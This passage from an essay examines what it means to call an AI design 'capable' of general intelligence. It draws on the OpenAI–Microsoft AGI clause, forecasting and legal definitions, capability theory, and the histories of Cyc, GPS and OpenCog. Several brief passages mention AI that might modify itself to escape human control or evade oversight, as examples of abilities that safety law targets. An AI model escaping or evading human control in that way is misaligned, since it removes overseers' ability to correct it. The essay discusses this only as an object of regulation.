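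The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the AGI clause. Aguilera Briones is a little more careful, pointing out that the published terms do not show whether the panel still has any role or why the companies changed their minds. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, seems to agree with Willison. When a reporter asked in September 2026 whether the company was formally declaring AGI with its new model GPT-6 Astra, he replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

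This history is good evidence for Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' position. Two companies with excellent lawyers and strong reasons to get the definition right tried a board's judgement, a profit figure and a panel, then replaced the label with dates, a percentage and a cap, which are the specific terms that the paper recommends. The evidence is limited because nobody ever used the panel, which might have worked well. The change also made the word easier to use. Tech Trenches, a commentator's blog, contrasts the charter's test of economic value and the contract's test of profit with the personal judgement that Brockman offered at the launch. While rights and payments depended on the word, a declaration would have invited a lawsuit, but by September OpenAI could make one without putting either at risk.

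### A forecast that can accept the developer's word

OpenAI and Microsoft could drop the clause because nobody else was a party to it. A forecasting site has less freedom to change its terms, because altering a question after thousands of people have answered it would be unfair to them. Metaculus, where members predict future events and earn scores for accuracy, has a long-running question on when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. To count as general, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, assemble a complicated model car from instructions when it has suitable robotic hardware, and do very well on two benchmarks, one of academic knowledge and one of programming.

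Under the rules, the question is settled if somebody demonstrates a system that meets all the conditions, if the developers state confidently and credibly that an existing system can meet them, or if a small committee decides by majority vote. A developer could therefore settle the question without ever running the two-hour test with a judge, by stating credibly that the system would pass.

This rule is stricter than counting a system on its potential. It accepts testimony in place of a demonstration, but the system still needs the same ability. The testimony has to be about a system that exists and about four definite conditions. The complete design of Novamente could not have qualified, however confident its developers were, and neither could AIXI. A general announcement that AGI has arrived should not be enough either, because it doesn't commit the speaker to specific conditions such as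 the one about model cars.

Testimony is reasonable evidence when a false statement would be quickly exposed and would embarrass the person who made it. It is much weaker when the developer gains from the announcement and outsiders cannot try the system. The site's administrators have to judge which case applies, because the word "credible" does not settle it. That is tolerable because the stakes are low. A wrong resolution gives some forecasters better scores than they deserve and misleads people who use the site to follow the field. A contract worth billions would need better evidence, and the companies that had one did move from OpenAI's own judgement towards outside experts.

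### Laws that cover what a system might do

Lawmakers have an extra reason to look beyond demonstrations, since they want to prevent some abilities from ever being demonstrated in public. In 2025, the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Its definition of superintelligence covers AI that can operate on its own for long periods in open-ended settings, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that might escape human control. It also covers AI that somebody could *easily modify* to have these characteristics.

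Much depends on the meaning of "easily". Suppose a model meets every condition except that it does not retain its work from one day to the next, and an engineer could fix this in an afternoon by connecting it to a database. It would be strange for a law not to cover that model until the engineer had finished. OpenCog's developers, by contrast, would have needed years to complete the rest of their architecture, and might have failed. A court could tell these two cases apart, but it would have more trouble with a modification that takes a skilled team six months. A better text would limit the time, money or expertise the modification could require.

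The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to "general-purpose" models and avoids the term AGI. It defines these models as significantly general and able to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because that is hard to judge, the Act and the European Commission use the amount of computation used to train a model as a guide. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities". Providers of models with such capabilities must assess and reduce serious risks. A computer that performs 10^18 operations per second would reach 10^23 operations in about 28 hours and 10^25 in about 116 days.

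The presumption comes close to judging a system before anyone has seen what it can do. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model *will* cross the higher threshold, which may be well before training ends. The company can then argue that its model is an exception and poses no such risks. In effect, the Act puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas it normally falls on whoever wants to call a system an AGI.

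Training computation is a crude guide to capability. A badly designed search could use 10^25 operations and learn nothing useful. Chollet's ideal system, which learns a great deal from very little, might stay below both thresholds and be far more capable than the models above them. The Act partly allows for this by letting the Commission designate a smaller model on other grounds. Still, the rule covers only systems that have actually been run, so it doesn't apply to a design on paper, which has used no computing power.

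None of this gives the label itself any force. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reported that when Brockman announced the "AGI era", the only American review of the model was voluntary and Europe required no check before release. Newer proposals also do not depend on whether a system is judged to be AGI. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for a debate on whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off limits. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes a plan by Sam Altman and Brockman for laboratories to agree on limits to superintelligence, with safeguards required before each step up. The plan would still need a way to measure each step, but nobody would have to decide which step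 made a system an AGI.

### When a possible ability is enough

Regulating a system for an ability that nobody will credit it with can be consistent, because the harm a mistake does depends on what the answer is used for. The mistake can be a false positive, which credits the system with an ability it lacks, or a false negative, which overlooks an ability it has. Aguilera Briones notes that false positives can be acceptable in a rule meant to trigger early protection when they would not be in a public verdict.

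Suppose a safety test costs $10 million and would prevent $10 billion of damage if a model turned out to have a dangerous ability. The test is worth its cost if the chance of that ability is above 0.1%. Suppose also that a verdict of AGI would release OpenAI from paying Microsoft $1 billion. A mistake in either direction leaves $1 billion with the wrong company, so the verdict should be AGI only if the chance that the system qualifies is above 50%. A 5% chance would therefore easily justify the test but fall far short of justifying an end to the payments.

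Scientific credit should probably require even more than 50%. If researchers wrongly accept that a design is an AGI, others may copy it or abandon better ideas, and the mistake can last for years. If they wrongly withhold credit from a design that works, its developers can correct the mistake by building the system and demonstrating it, although the delay could be serious for a small team without money to build anything.

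But precaution does not justify every safety rule. Banning a useful model might cost $5 billion in lost benefits. With the same $10 billion of possible damage, a ban that fully prevented it would be worthwhile only if the chance of the dangerous ability were above 50%. The possibility that a system has such an ability may therefore justify testing it, watching it closely or limiting who can use it, without justifying a ban. If the possible damage is much greater than $10 billion, as many supporters of a ban believe, a lower probability would be enough to justify one, but then their case depends on the size of the damage and they should argue for that directly.

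A bare possibility can't be enough either. Any laptop that runs Python could in principle run a generally intelligent program, if someone knew how to write it and the laptop had enough memory. A regulator who considered the possible damage unlimited would have to inspect every laptop, because any chance above zero would justify an inspection. It is more sensible to ask for some evidence that the ability could appear within a definite period and with resources that people actually have. A large model's good performance on related tasks is such evidence, but the claim that OpenCog's search would eventually produce the ability is not.

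Different standards of proof also make it harder for a company to choose whichever answer suits it. If its president tells investors that a model is an AGI, a regulator can treat the statement as a reason to test the model without accepting the statement as true. The company would then face extra scrutiny, and would still have to prove its claim before anyone owed it credit or money.

A safety rule written in this way applies to systems that may have certain abilities, such as planning an attack on a computer network or evading human control, without classifying them as AGI. An inspector can check for each ability separately. Whoever drafts the rule has to decide how likely an ability must be, how soon it might appear, and how much modification to allow for. If the rule used the term "AGI" instead, a court would have to make all of those decisions.

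## Three meanings of "capable"

People who call a design capable of general intelligence may mean any of three things. A system is capable *in principle* if it would meet the criteria given unlimited time or memory, or further construction. It is capable *in practice* if it would meet them now, with resources somebody could get. Its ability is *demonstrated* once it has met them in a test that others can inspect or repeat. A safety rule about a possible ability has to state how soon the ability might appear and how much extra work it would take, but people who call a design capable seldom state either.

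People make the same distinctions about each other. Almost any adult can speak Portuguese in the sense that they could learn it, but far fewer could hold a conversation in it this afternoon, and fewer still have passed an exam. These claims are hard to mix up because people know roughly how long it takes to learn a language, whereas nobody knows how long it would take to finish an untried AI architecture or whether it would then work. In the LessWrong argument, OpenCog's defender meant ability in principle, the critics wanted ability in practice, and the person who proposed a Turing test wanted a demonstration.

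### What "if it tried" means

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin argue that, roughly, a model can do something in practice if it would reliably succeed when it tried. They reach this view by criticizing simpler tests, using the example of an imaginary man who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries.

One correct answer proves little, because Kevin may have guessed. A program that picks every word at random can do hardly anything, yet with enough luck it could answer any question perfectly. Nor does one wrong answer prove much, since the light may have been bad, and language models often do much better when someone rewords the question. Even a long run of correct answers can mislead. Kevin may have memorised these particular vases, or he may be picking out the most worn ones, which happen to be the forgeries.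 BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from others largely by using rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises.

Harding and Sharadin count a model as trying to add if adding is the best explanation of its output, a definition that does not assume the model has a will. Suppose a model is asked for 23 + 34 and answers 57. If it is adding, the answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces "+". A model told to answer 57 to every question fails the first check. To find out whether a model has an ability, a tester asks many questions under several sets of conditions and sets aside the answers that were not attempts. The tester then looks for at least one set of conditions in which the remaining answers are reliably right.

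For a trained model, this usually gives a definite answer, even for abilities that nobody has tested. A model can have an ability in practice without ever demonstrating it. For example, a model behind a filter that blocks every harmful reply can still have the ability to write such replies.

An untrained network has the same architecture as a trained one, but with random numbers in place of learned parameters. Its output looks much like that of the random program. No task explains that output, so the network never tries to do anything. Taken literally, "whenever it tries, it succeeds" is true of the network, just as a footballer who has never taken a penalty has never missed one. Harding and Sharadin warn against crediting a model with an ability if it attempts the task on only a few questions. This warning has to be a firm requirement, because otherwise the untrained network would count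 as able to do everything.

Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and parameters together. Training changes the parameters, so calling the network capable because it could learn credits one model with the abilities of another. They admit that this way of counting models is largely a convention. It suits language models whose parameters stay fixed in use, but not a system such as NARS, whose beliefs change with each new piece of evidence. Their more general rule, which treats whatever stays the same across all the tests as part of the system, works better there. In NARS, that would include its method of learning. "If it tried" could then mean "if it had a month of lessons and then tried", which somebody can test.

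An unbuilt design has no output to explain. One can still say that it would succeed if somebody built it and it tried, but most of the doubt is about building it. It is also unclear which system "it" refers to, because Pennachin and Goertzel expected to make many changes to Novamente during construction, and the same design could have led to several different systems, some much better than others. "If it tried" is meaningful only when a design is complete enough for someone to work out its behaviour from the description, as with a sorting algorithm.

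### Representing a solution and finding one

People often argue that a system is capable in principle by proving that it is universal, meaning it can run any program that any computer can run. Language models have this property under the right conditions. But on its own, a model that reads a limited amount of text at a time is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Such a machine cannot even check whether brackets match in arbitrarily long texts.

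Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed this limit by giving Google's model Flan-U-PaLM 540B an external read-write memory. With a specially designed set of prompts, the combination imitated a universal Turing machine exactly, without any change to the model's parameters. The machine has 15 states and two symbols, so its rules fit in a table of 30 entries. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) does without the external memory. The model uses its own output as a queue, reading old text from one end while adding new text to the other. This requires that there be no limit on how much the model can write.

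If any program is generally intelligent, these systems could run it, given enough time and memory. By the loosest standard of ability in principle, then, Flan-U-PaLM with a memory was already an AGI in 2023. The table of 30 rules also meets that standard if a person applies the rules by hand with unlimited time and paper, so the ability to run any program cannot be what makes a system intelligent.

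Universality describes what a system can represent. A universal machine can run a program for general intelligence once somebody has found the program, but the proofs of universality give no method for finding it.

The account of "trying" needs some care because Harding and Sharadin let the tester choose the prompt. A prompt that contained a complete chess program would make the model play well. The checks for trying would not detect this, since the moves would depend on the position and not on the wording of the request. Harding and Sharadin suggest a remedy when they write that very complex software around a model should count as part of a new model. The ability would then belong to the combination of model and program, as with a harness, and most of the credit would go to whoever wrote the chess program.

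The difference between a possible success and a likely one can also be quantified. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by a model's chance of success within a computing budget. Below one threshold, success is so unlikely that it is effectively impossible, and above a higher one it is reliable. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If the chance per attempt is 1 in 10^30, a billion attempts per second for the age of the universe would give the model about a 0.04% chance of solving the problem. Both problems are solvable in principle, because neither chance is zero. The chances depend on the model's current parameters, so more training could raise them, but somebody would have to do the training to find out.

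### The Z3, a universal computer in principle

Historians of computing have a similar dispute about the Z3, which Konrad Zuse built in Berlin between 1938 and 1941. It read arithmetic instructions from a punched tape and carried them out in order. It had no conditional branching, which lets a program do different things depending on a result. Most programs need this, so the Z3 looks more like an automatic calculator than a modern computer.

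Rojas (1997), in *How to Make Zuse's Z3 a Universal Computer*, proved that the Z3 could nevertheless perform any computation that other computers with the same limited memory can perform. An operator first glues the ends of the tape together, so that the program repeats. The program then carries out *every* alternative each time round, but arranges the arithmetic so that only the chosen one has any effect. To replace a stored number *a* with the result of a calculation *r* in the chosen alternative only, it computes

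$$a_{\text{new}} = a\cdot t + (1-t)\cdot r$$

where *t* is 0 in the chosen alternative and 1 in all the others. If *a* is 5 and *r* is 9, the chosen alternative gives 5 × 0 + 1 × 9 = 9, and any other gives 5 × 1 + 0 × 9 = 5, which leaves the number as it was.

The program must also work out *t* by arithmetic alone. If the choice is number *z* and the current alternative is number *j*, it computes *d* = (*z* − *j*)² and divides *d* by *d* − 0.001. The result is 0 when the numbers match and slightly more than 1 when they do not. With *z* = 5 and *j* = 3, for example, the result is 4 ÷ 3.999, or about 1.00025. Adding 65,536 and then subtracting it removes the excess, because the Z3 cannot store the last digits of such a large number.

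The same trick lets the program calculate a memory address and fetch the number stored there, which the Z3 could not do directly. The program reads every location and keeps only the number at that address. This takes about ten arithmetical operations per location, so fetching one number from a memory of 64 locations would take about 640 operations. Rojas had no other clean way to end a computation, so the program stops the loop by dividing zero by zero, which triggered a safety feature that halted the Z3 and lit a lamp.

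Rojas concludes that the Z3 is equivalent to today's computers in the abstract, but not "in the way the Z3 was really programmed". Nobody would have used it in the way that equivalence requires. He also notes that a strictly universal computer needs unlimited memory, so nobody has ever built one. The looser standard, equivalence in the abstract, includes even a calculator with a loop of tape.

The case for the Z3 is still much better than the usual case for an unfinished AGI, because Rojas wrote out the construction. Anyone can check each step and estimate how long a program would take. OpenCog's defender had only a search that might eventually find the right program. Few people would have accepted Rojas's conclusion if he had argued only that some arrangement of holes in the tape must work.

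### Block's table of conversations

Ned Block's machine that answers from stored replies is the clearest case of a system that would perform perfectly but could never exist. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a large team of programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour. They keep the ones in which the second speaker replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on.

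The machine would pass any Turing test of up to an hour, but in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever joke, one of the programmers thought of the joke. Block concludes that intelligence cannot be just the capacity to give sensible replies, because how a system produces them also matters.

Harding and Sharadin would probably call the machine capable of conversation, since they accept that someone who had memorised every Ming vase could detect forgeries. They and Block need not disagree, because a machine can be able to converse without being intelligent. But a big enough lookup table would count as AGI under a definition that considers only what a system can do.

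Block considered the objection that the table would be impossibly large. On one rough estimate, there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences, which makes 10^1500 possible conversations. He replied that the machine only has to be *logically* possible, because he was attacking a definition of "intelligence", and one imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

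Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that point but asks how long a test such a machine could pass in the real universe. He estimates the largest possible memory as follows:

1. Suppose that each bit needs a cube only 10^−35 metres across, roughly the smallest length that has a meaning in physics. A cubic metre then holds 10^105 bits.
2. The part of the universe that could affect any one place is smaller than 10^79 cubic metres, so it holds at most 10^184 bits. Shieber rounds this up to 10^200.
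3. Each extra bit of conversation doubles the number of possible conversations. A memory of 10^200 bits can therefore cover conversations of only about 670 bits, because 2^670 is already more than 10^200.
4. English carries about one bit per letter, so 670 bits is about 140 words, which people can say in less than a minute.

The limit hardly depends on how many bits the universe can hold. Even if it could hold 10^1200 bits, the limit would be only about 800 words, or four minutes. *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) lowers the limit further by accounting for the time signals take to cross the memory.

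| Assumption about the memory | Longest test it could cover |
|---|---|
| Fills the visible universe, with signals taking no time | 36.6 seconds |
| Same density, but signals must arrive in time | 26.9 seconds |
| Capacity limited by surface area, as quantum gravity suggests | 18.0 seconds |
| One mile in radius, at the first row's density | 23.1 seconds |
| One mile in radius, at a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

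A machine could still pass a longer test if it had stored only the conversations that came up. Shieber answers this with statistics. If a system can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations and a judge picks 100 at random, the chance that it handles more than 75 is less than about 1 in 500. With 1,000 conversations and the same pass rate, the chance is about 1 in 10^27. So a system that passes can almost certainly handle at least half of all conversations, and storing half of them instead of all saves only as much space as shortening each conversation by one bit.

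This argument is also the best way to infer ability in practice from a demonstration, because it shows how success on a sample can support a claim about untried problems. It works only if the tester chooses the questions freely. If a company picks them, outsiders learn very little about how the system would handle others, which is why Shieber warns about the "cooked demo". Real judges cannot choose evenly from all possible conversations, so his exact odds do not apply to real tests.

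Shieber claims only that Block's table is no reason to doubt that anything that passes a Turing test is intelligent. The calculation rules out the pure table, but not a machine that combines some stored replies with other tricks, as Block himself suggested. This matters for AGI because the table's complete design fits in a paragraph and nobody doubts what it would do, so if ability in principle were enough, Block would have designed a conversational AGI in 1981.

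### Why the cost matters

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that some philosophical questions make little sense unless we consider the time and memory a computation needs, which many people treat as an engineering detail. Block's table shows that some program could pass a Turing test of any fixed length. Anyone who thinks that computers can never pass one must therefore claim that every such program would be impossibly large or slow, or too hard to find. The alternative is to concede that a computer could pass and argue that passing isn't enough.

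Aaronson's main distinction is between polynomial and exponential growth. If a problem of size *n* takes *n*² steps, size 100 takes 10,000 steps. If it takes 2^*n* steps, size 100 takes about 1.3 × 10^30 steps. A distinction between *n* and 2*n* steps may stop mattering with next year's hardware, while a distinction between finite and infinite steps puts a second and a trillion years in the same category. The distinction between polynomial and exponential growth is coarser than the first and finer than the second, and it usually matches what people care about.

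Aaronson gives the example of the largest prime number known in 2011, which was 2^43,112,609 − 1. "The next prime after that one" also describes exactly one number, and it is easy to write a program that would eventually print it, but nobody would say they knew the number. He suggests that to know a prime is to have a fast way of getting from its description to its digits. "The shortest program that would pass every test of general intelligence" similarly describes a program without giving a fast way to find it. A universal search would eventually reach that program if it exists, but the person who wrote the search doesn't yet have the program.

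Another of Aaronson's examples bears on the claim that random mutation would eventually turn OpenCog into anything. Creationists compare evolution to a tornado that assembles a Boeing 747 in a junkyard. Aaronson answers that tornadoes would eventually assemble one, but the expected number needed grows exponentially with the number of parts. Simulated evolution often finds good solutions in a number of steps that grows only polynomially. Both processes would eventually succeed, so saying that OpenCog's search would too does not show that it was more like evolution than like the tornado.

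An exponential method can be practical, however, if the problems are small enough. A method that takes 2^*n* steps is good enough if *n* never exceeds 20, since a laptop can take a million steps in an instant. Block suggests that human brains may not avoid exponential growth altogether, and may only put it off for long enough to be useful. A rule that excluded every exponential method might therefore exclude humans. For a claim about a particular system, it is better to ask how much computation the system needs for problems of the size it will actually face.

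Some philosophers hold that a compact program that talked exactly like Block's table would have a mind because it was compact, since only real concepts and reasoning could save so much space. Aaronson finds this idea extremely interesting but declines to endorse it. The idea does not affect whether a program is capable in practice, because a program that fits in a computer can be tested whether or not it has a mind.

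No one has proved that passing a Turing test must take vast computing resources. Aaronson saw little hope of such a proof, since mathematicians could not settle even simpler questions about the limits of computation. Language models have since passed some versions of the test with a tiny fraction of the table's memory, so the claim is false for those versions. Aaronson also credits Gil Kalai with the suggestion that an efficient program might exist but take exponential resources to find.

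### Attempts to prove that AGI is out of reach

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that AGI is mathematically impossible, not just expensive, because human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. They reject two replies, one based on theorems showing that a large enough neural network can approximate a very wide class of functions, and the other on the principle that a computer can simulate any physical process.

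The approximation theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. This leaves a gap in the argument that AGI is possible, but it doesn't prove that AGI is impossible. A system could also solve a wide range of problems without being an accurate model of a person, just as an aeroplane can fly without being an accurate model of a bird.

Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024) offered a formal proof about Kalai's worry, the cost of finding a suitable program. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out their argument and disputes it. An imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit, that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance:

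$$P(A\text{ makes a human-like choice})\;\ge\;\frac{h}{b}+\varepsilon$$

Here *b* is the number of possible behaviours, and *h* is the number that would be human-like in a given situation. The examples come from a distribution 𝒟, which describes how often each pairing of situation and behaviour occurs. If 5 of 100 behaviours are human-like, random choice succeeds 5% of the time, and the program has to beat that by the small margin ε. She only needs a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

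Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this is intractable, meaning that as the problem grows, the work soon exceeds what any computer can do. They start from a problem already known to be intractable. Someone supplies examples of inputs and outputs, and promises that either a short, efficient program predicts the outputs perfectly or no short program does appreciably better than guessing. The problem is to say which. If Dr Ingenia had a method that always worked, she could solve this problem by running the method and checking whether the program it found beat guessing on fresh examples. They conclude that she cannot have such a method, because the problem is intractable.

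Guerzhoy replies that 𝒟 changes meaning during the argument. At first it stands for how people behave, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learned human behaviour would not have to work on all of those distributions, because human behaviour has a great deal of structure. For instance, a chess player's moves obey the rules of chess, which excludes most conceivable patterns in advance.

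To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces "human-like behaviour" with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. Every step still holds, yet neural networks learned to do this years ago. The same proof would also make it intractable to learn to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey, a trivial task. The early networks that succeeded on ImageNet had a suitable *inductive bias*, a built-in tendency to look for some patterns before others. A learner with the wrong bias might have failed on the same pictures.

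One could repair the argument by pointing out that people can follow algorithms, including ones that scramble a message so well that nobody could learn the rule from examples. Guerzhoy answers that people usually do this on paper. If the examples include the intermediate steps, learning may become much easier. If they leave out a secret key, the task is impossible, but for a reason that has little to do with intelligence.

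Guerzhoy seems clearly right that the theorem does not establish its headline claim. Guerzhoy also acknowledges that the rebuttal does not show AGI is achievable. Human behaviour might still be too hard to learn, and nobody may ever find a good enough inductive bias.

Worst-case results count against a design whose developers promise that it will learn *any* task in a reasonable time. A developer who promises useful results within a year has to rely on some structure in the problems, and should be able to say what that structure is.

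Neither argument applies to a design that makes the more modest promise. Novamente's developers, for example, needed their system to learn from the kinds of experience they planned to give it, not from every distribution that a computer can sample. Critics trying to show that the system would fail, and developers trying to show that it would succeed, would both have to describe that experience precisely, work out which patterns the design learns easily, and prove whether the two match.

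## Whether a design can be judged before it runs

Hardly any AGI project comes with a proof of that kind. Developers usually publish a description, and readers have to judge from it whether the system would work. Researchers have judged systems this way since the 1950s, so there is a long record of how useful such descriptions are.

### Misleading names and missing programs

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (1976) criticised the habit of naming parts of a program after what the programmer hopes they will do, which makes unfinished work look finished. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his main example, in which a researcher calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". Both readers and the researcher may then assume that the program understands something. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead,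 and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

The same remedy, removing the names, works on diagrams. The steps of MOSES, OpenCog's search over programs, would still make sense without the name. But if a design has a box labelled "creativity" between boxes labelled "memory" and "planning", the diagram without its labels shows only that something passes from one box to the next. McDermott thought that even the General Problem Solver should have had a duller name, and suggested "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

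Mitchell finds the same fault in the names of tests. After programs beat people on the "General Language Understanding Evaluation", for example, journalists reported that machines now understood language better than humans. The test covered only a limited version of that ability, and programs could do well on it with shortcuts like BERT's. Names can mislead people about working systems too, but an outsider can at least test a working system on other tasks.

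The other habit is describing programs that don't exist. A researcher writes a first version, notices what is wrong with it and works out how a second version would fix it. The researcher then publishes a paper describing the second version, with an admission somewhere that "only a preliminary version of the program was actually implemented", which McDermott used as a section heading. Other researchers may avoid the problem because it looks solved, although nobody knows whether the improvements work.

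McDermott's remedy was to insist on a thorough report of the first version. He also wanted other people to be able to run the program and find out how far they could depart from the author's examples before it failed. He did not think his colleagues were dishonest. He admitted to the same faults himself, and he ended by calling most AI workers responsible people who do good work in a difficult field.

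People were slow to take the advice. Eleven years later Merry (1987), in *Once a lemon, always a lemon*, was still complaining on an AI mailing list about papers that say what a program does but hardly anything about how it does it, and nothing about the special fixes that make it work in one particular case. Without these details, nobody can build on the program. Merry added that promising early results often never get beyond toy problems, and that most of the work lies in taking them further.

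Novamente's developers deserve credit for saying openly that they had written about a quarter of the code. Readers still couldn't tell from this whether the other three quarters would work.

### What a description leaves open

Even a precisely described architecture leaves much of a system undecided. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026) proposes a mathematical language for comparing AGI architectures, including AIXI. In this framework, an architecture specifies which modules exist, how they connect, and what kinds of knowledge the system can hold and transform, but not the algorithms inside the modules or the particular models that hold the knowledge.

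One of their examples is a doctor who observes symptoms, decides on a diagnosis, prescribes a treatment and checks the outcome. This sequence stays the same throughout the doctor's career, while the doctor's knowledge of diseases becomes more refined. A newly qualified doctor, a great doctor and a quack could all follow the same sequence, so someone who knew only the sequence could not tell which of them to consult.

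de los Riscos and colleagues therefore separate three things that people often run together: guarantees that follow from the architecture, capabilities of a particular agent built to it, and measurements of how well that agent performs. The guarantees can be useful. They are often more useful for ruling an ability out than for establishing it. If a system has nowhere to keep information between one day and the next, it will not remember yesterday's conversation, and nobody has to build it to find that out. If it does have a long-term memory, it might still store the wrong things or fail to find them again.

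A more detailed specification helps, but some problems appear only when somebody writes the program. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), AI coding agents worked from the documentation of standard command-line tools, including grep, which searches text, and less, which displays it one screen at a time. The documentation for grep alone ran to about 17 pages. The agents first turned the documentation into a checklist of features and a set of tests, and then had a design stage in which they tried to resolve any ambiguities.

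Many important ambiguities became apparent only later, when features interacted or the agents had to make a concrete choice. A correct plan also did not guarantee a correct program. The plan for `less` listed incremental scrolling as a requirement for several options, but the agents never implemented it, so the finished program accepted those options and ignored them. These are small tools with decades of documentation, whereas the designers of an AGI have no manual specifying what the finished system should do in each situation.

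People can test some designs without a computer by carrying out the instructions by hand. Moews and Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, describe how Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon did this with the Logic Theorist, which some people regard as the first AI program. They wrote it in 1955 and 1956 in a pseudocode, an informal programming language that no machine could run. The first version that ran on a machine came later and used a different language. Moews and Shrager have now made the pseudocode version run, which suggests that the original description was fairly complete.

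Simulating a design by hand works when each step is definite and there are few steps. When a design is vaguer, people tend to fill the gaps with their own intelligence, often without noticing. For example, someone simulating a module called "choose a relevant memory" will use their own judgment of what is relevant, even if the design doesn't specify how to choose.

### Four designs and what became of them

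The best-known designs for general intelligence differ a good deal in how much of them anyone built.

| Design | Specified | Built | Shown | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Problem Solver (1957) | One method for any problem described in a suitable form | A running program | Solutions to problems in logic and trigonometry, and to puzzles | Newell went on to Soar |
| Cyc (1984) | Common sense written in formal logic, as a basis for learning by reading | A very large knowledge base and a reasoning program | Commercial and government applications | Still in development when its founder died in 2023 |
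| CogPrime and Hyperon | Several methods of reasoning and learning that share one memory | Parts of CogPrime; an early version of Hyperon | Data analysis and virtual dogs, with CogPrime's parts | Hyperon replaced the older code |
| LeCun's architecture (2022) | Six modules for perceiving, predicting and planning | Models for perception and prediction | Video recognition and simple tasks with a robot arm | LeCun left Meta and founded a company to pursue it |

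The General Problem Solver (GPS) grew out of the Logic Theorist, which had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. *Machine Cognition Models* (2012) describes the main idea of GPS as a clean separation of general knowledge, such as the advice to divide a problem that is too hard to solve whole, from knowledge specific to one task, such as the rules for rewriting a formula. A user could in principle give GPS a new task by replacing only the task-specific knowledge.

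According to *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018), Newell and Simon extended a specification that had worked on symbolic logic to any task and proposed it as a theory of human problem solving. The method was fairly general. By the end of the 1960s, their General Problem Solver (GPS) had worked on eleven kinds of problem, including the Towers of Hanoi. But people had to describe each problem in terms of objects, the differences between them and the operations that reduce those differences, and much of the difficulty of a real problem lies in finding such a description. A reader of the specification in 1957 could have predicted that the method would apply to many tasks, but not how much of the work people would have to do first.

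Simon was much more confident. Mitchell quotes his 1960 forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. She traces such forecasts partly to what the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the "first-step fallacy", the belief that every success in a narrow task is progress along a continuous path to general intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

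Cyc is the most instructive of the four because its builders did far more work than they had planned. Douglas Lenat wanted to write down the knowledge that an encyclopedia takes for granted, such as the fact that people stay dead once they die. Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, reports Lenat's estimate that this would take a decade and about 300 programmer-years. By 2017 the project had taken well over 1,000 person-years, and the knowledge base contained about 24.5 million rules and other statements.

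Lenat expected Cyc to learn more and more by reading once it knew enough to understand what it read. Its developers found paying uses for it, but this never happened, and people went on writing most of its rules by hand. A lack of effort on the knowledge base doesn't explain the failure. Lenat's prediction seems to have been wrong, or at least wrong about how much Cyc had to know first. A project can therefore build what it specified and still not get the intelligence it expected.

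CogPrime has never had such a test. Goertzel, Pennachin and Nil Geisweiller set it out in 2014 in the two-volume book *Engineering General Intelligence*. Its planned parts included a reasoning system that handles uncertainty, the MOSES search and a mechanism for deciding what deserves attention, all sharing one large store of knowledge. OpenCog's developers wrote versions of these parts and used some of them in separate applications, but they did not complete the whole design. Around 2020 they began replacing the code with a new system, Hyperon, and they released an alpha version of it in 2024.

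Starting again was probably sensible, since the developers had learned a lot about the older software's weaknesses. But the LessWrong claim that OpenCog was already an AGI in 2014 is harder to assess because within about six years the developers had decided that the existing code needed rewriting.

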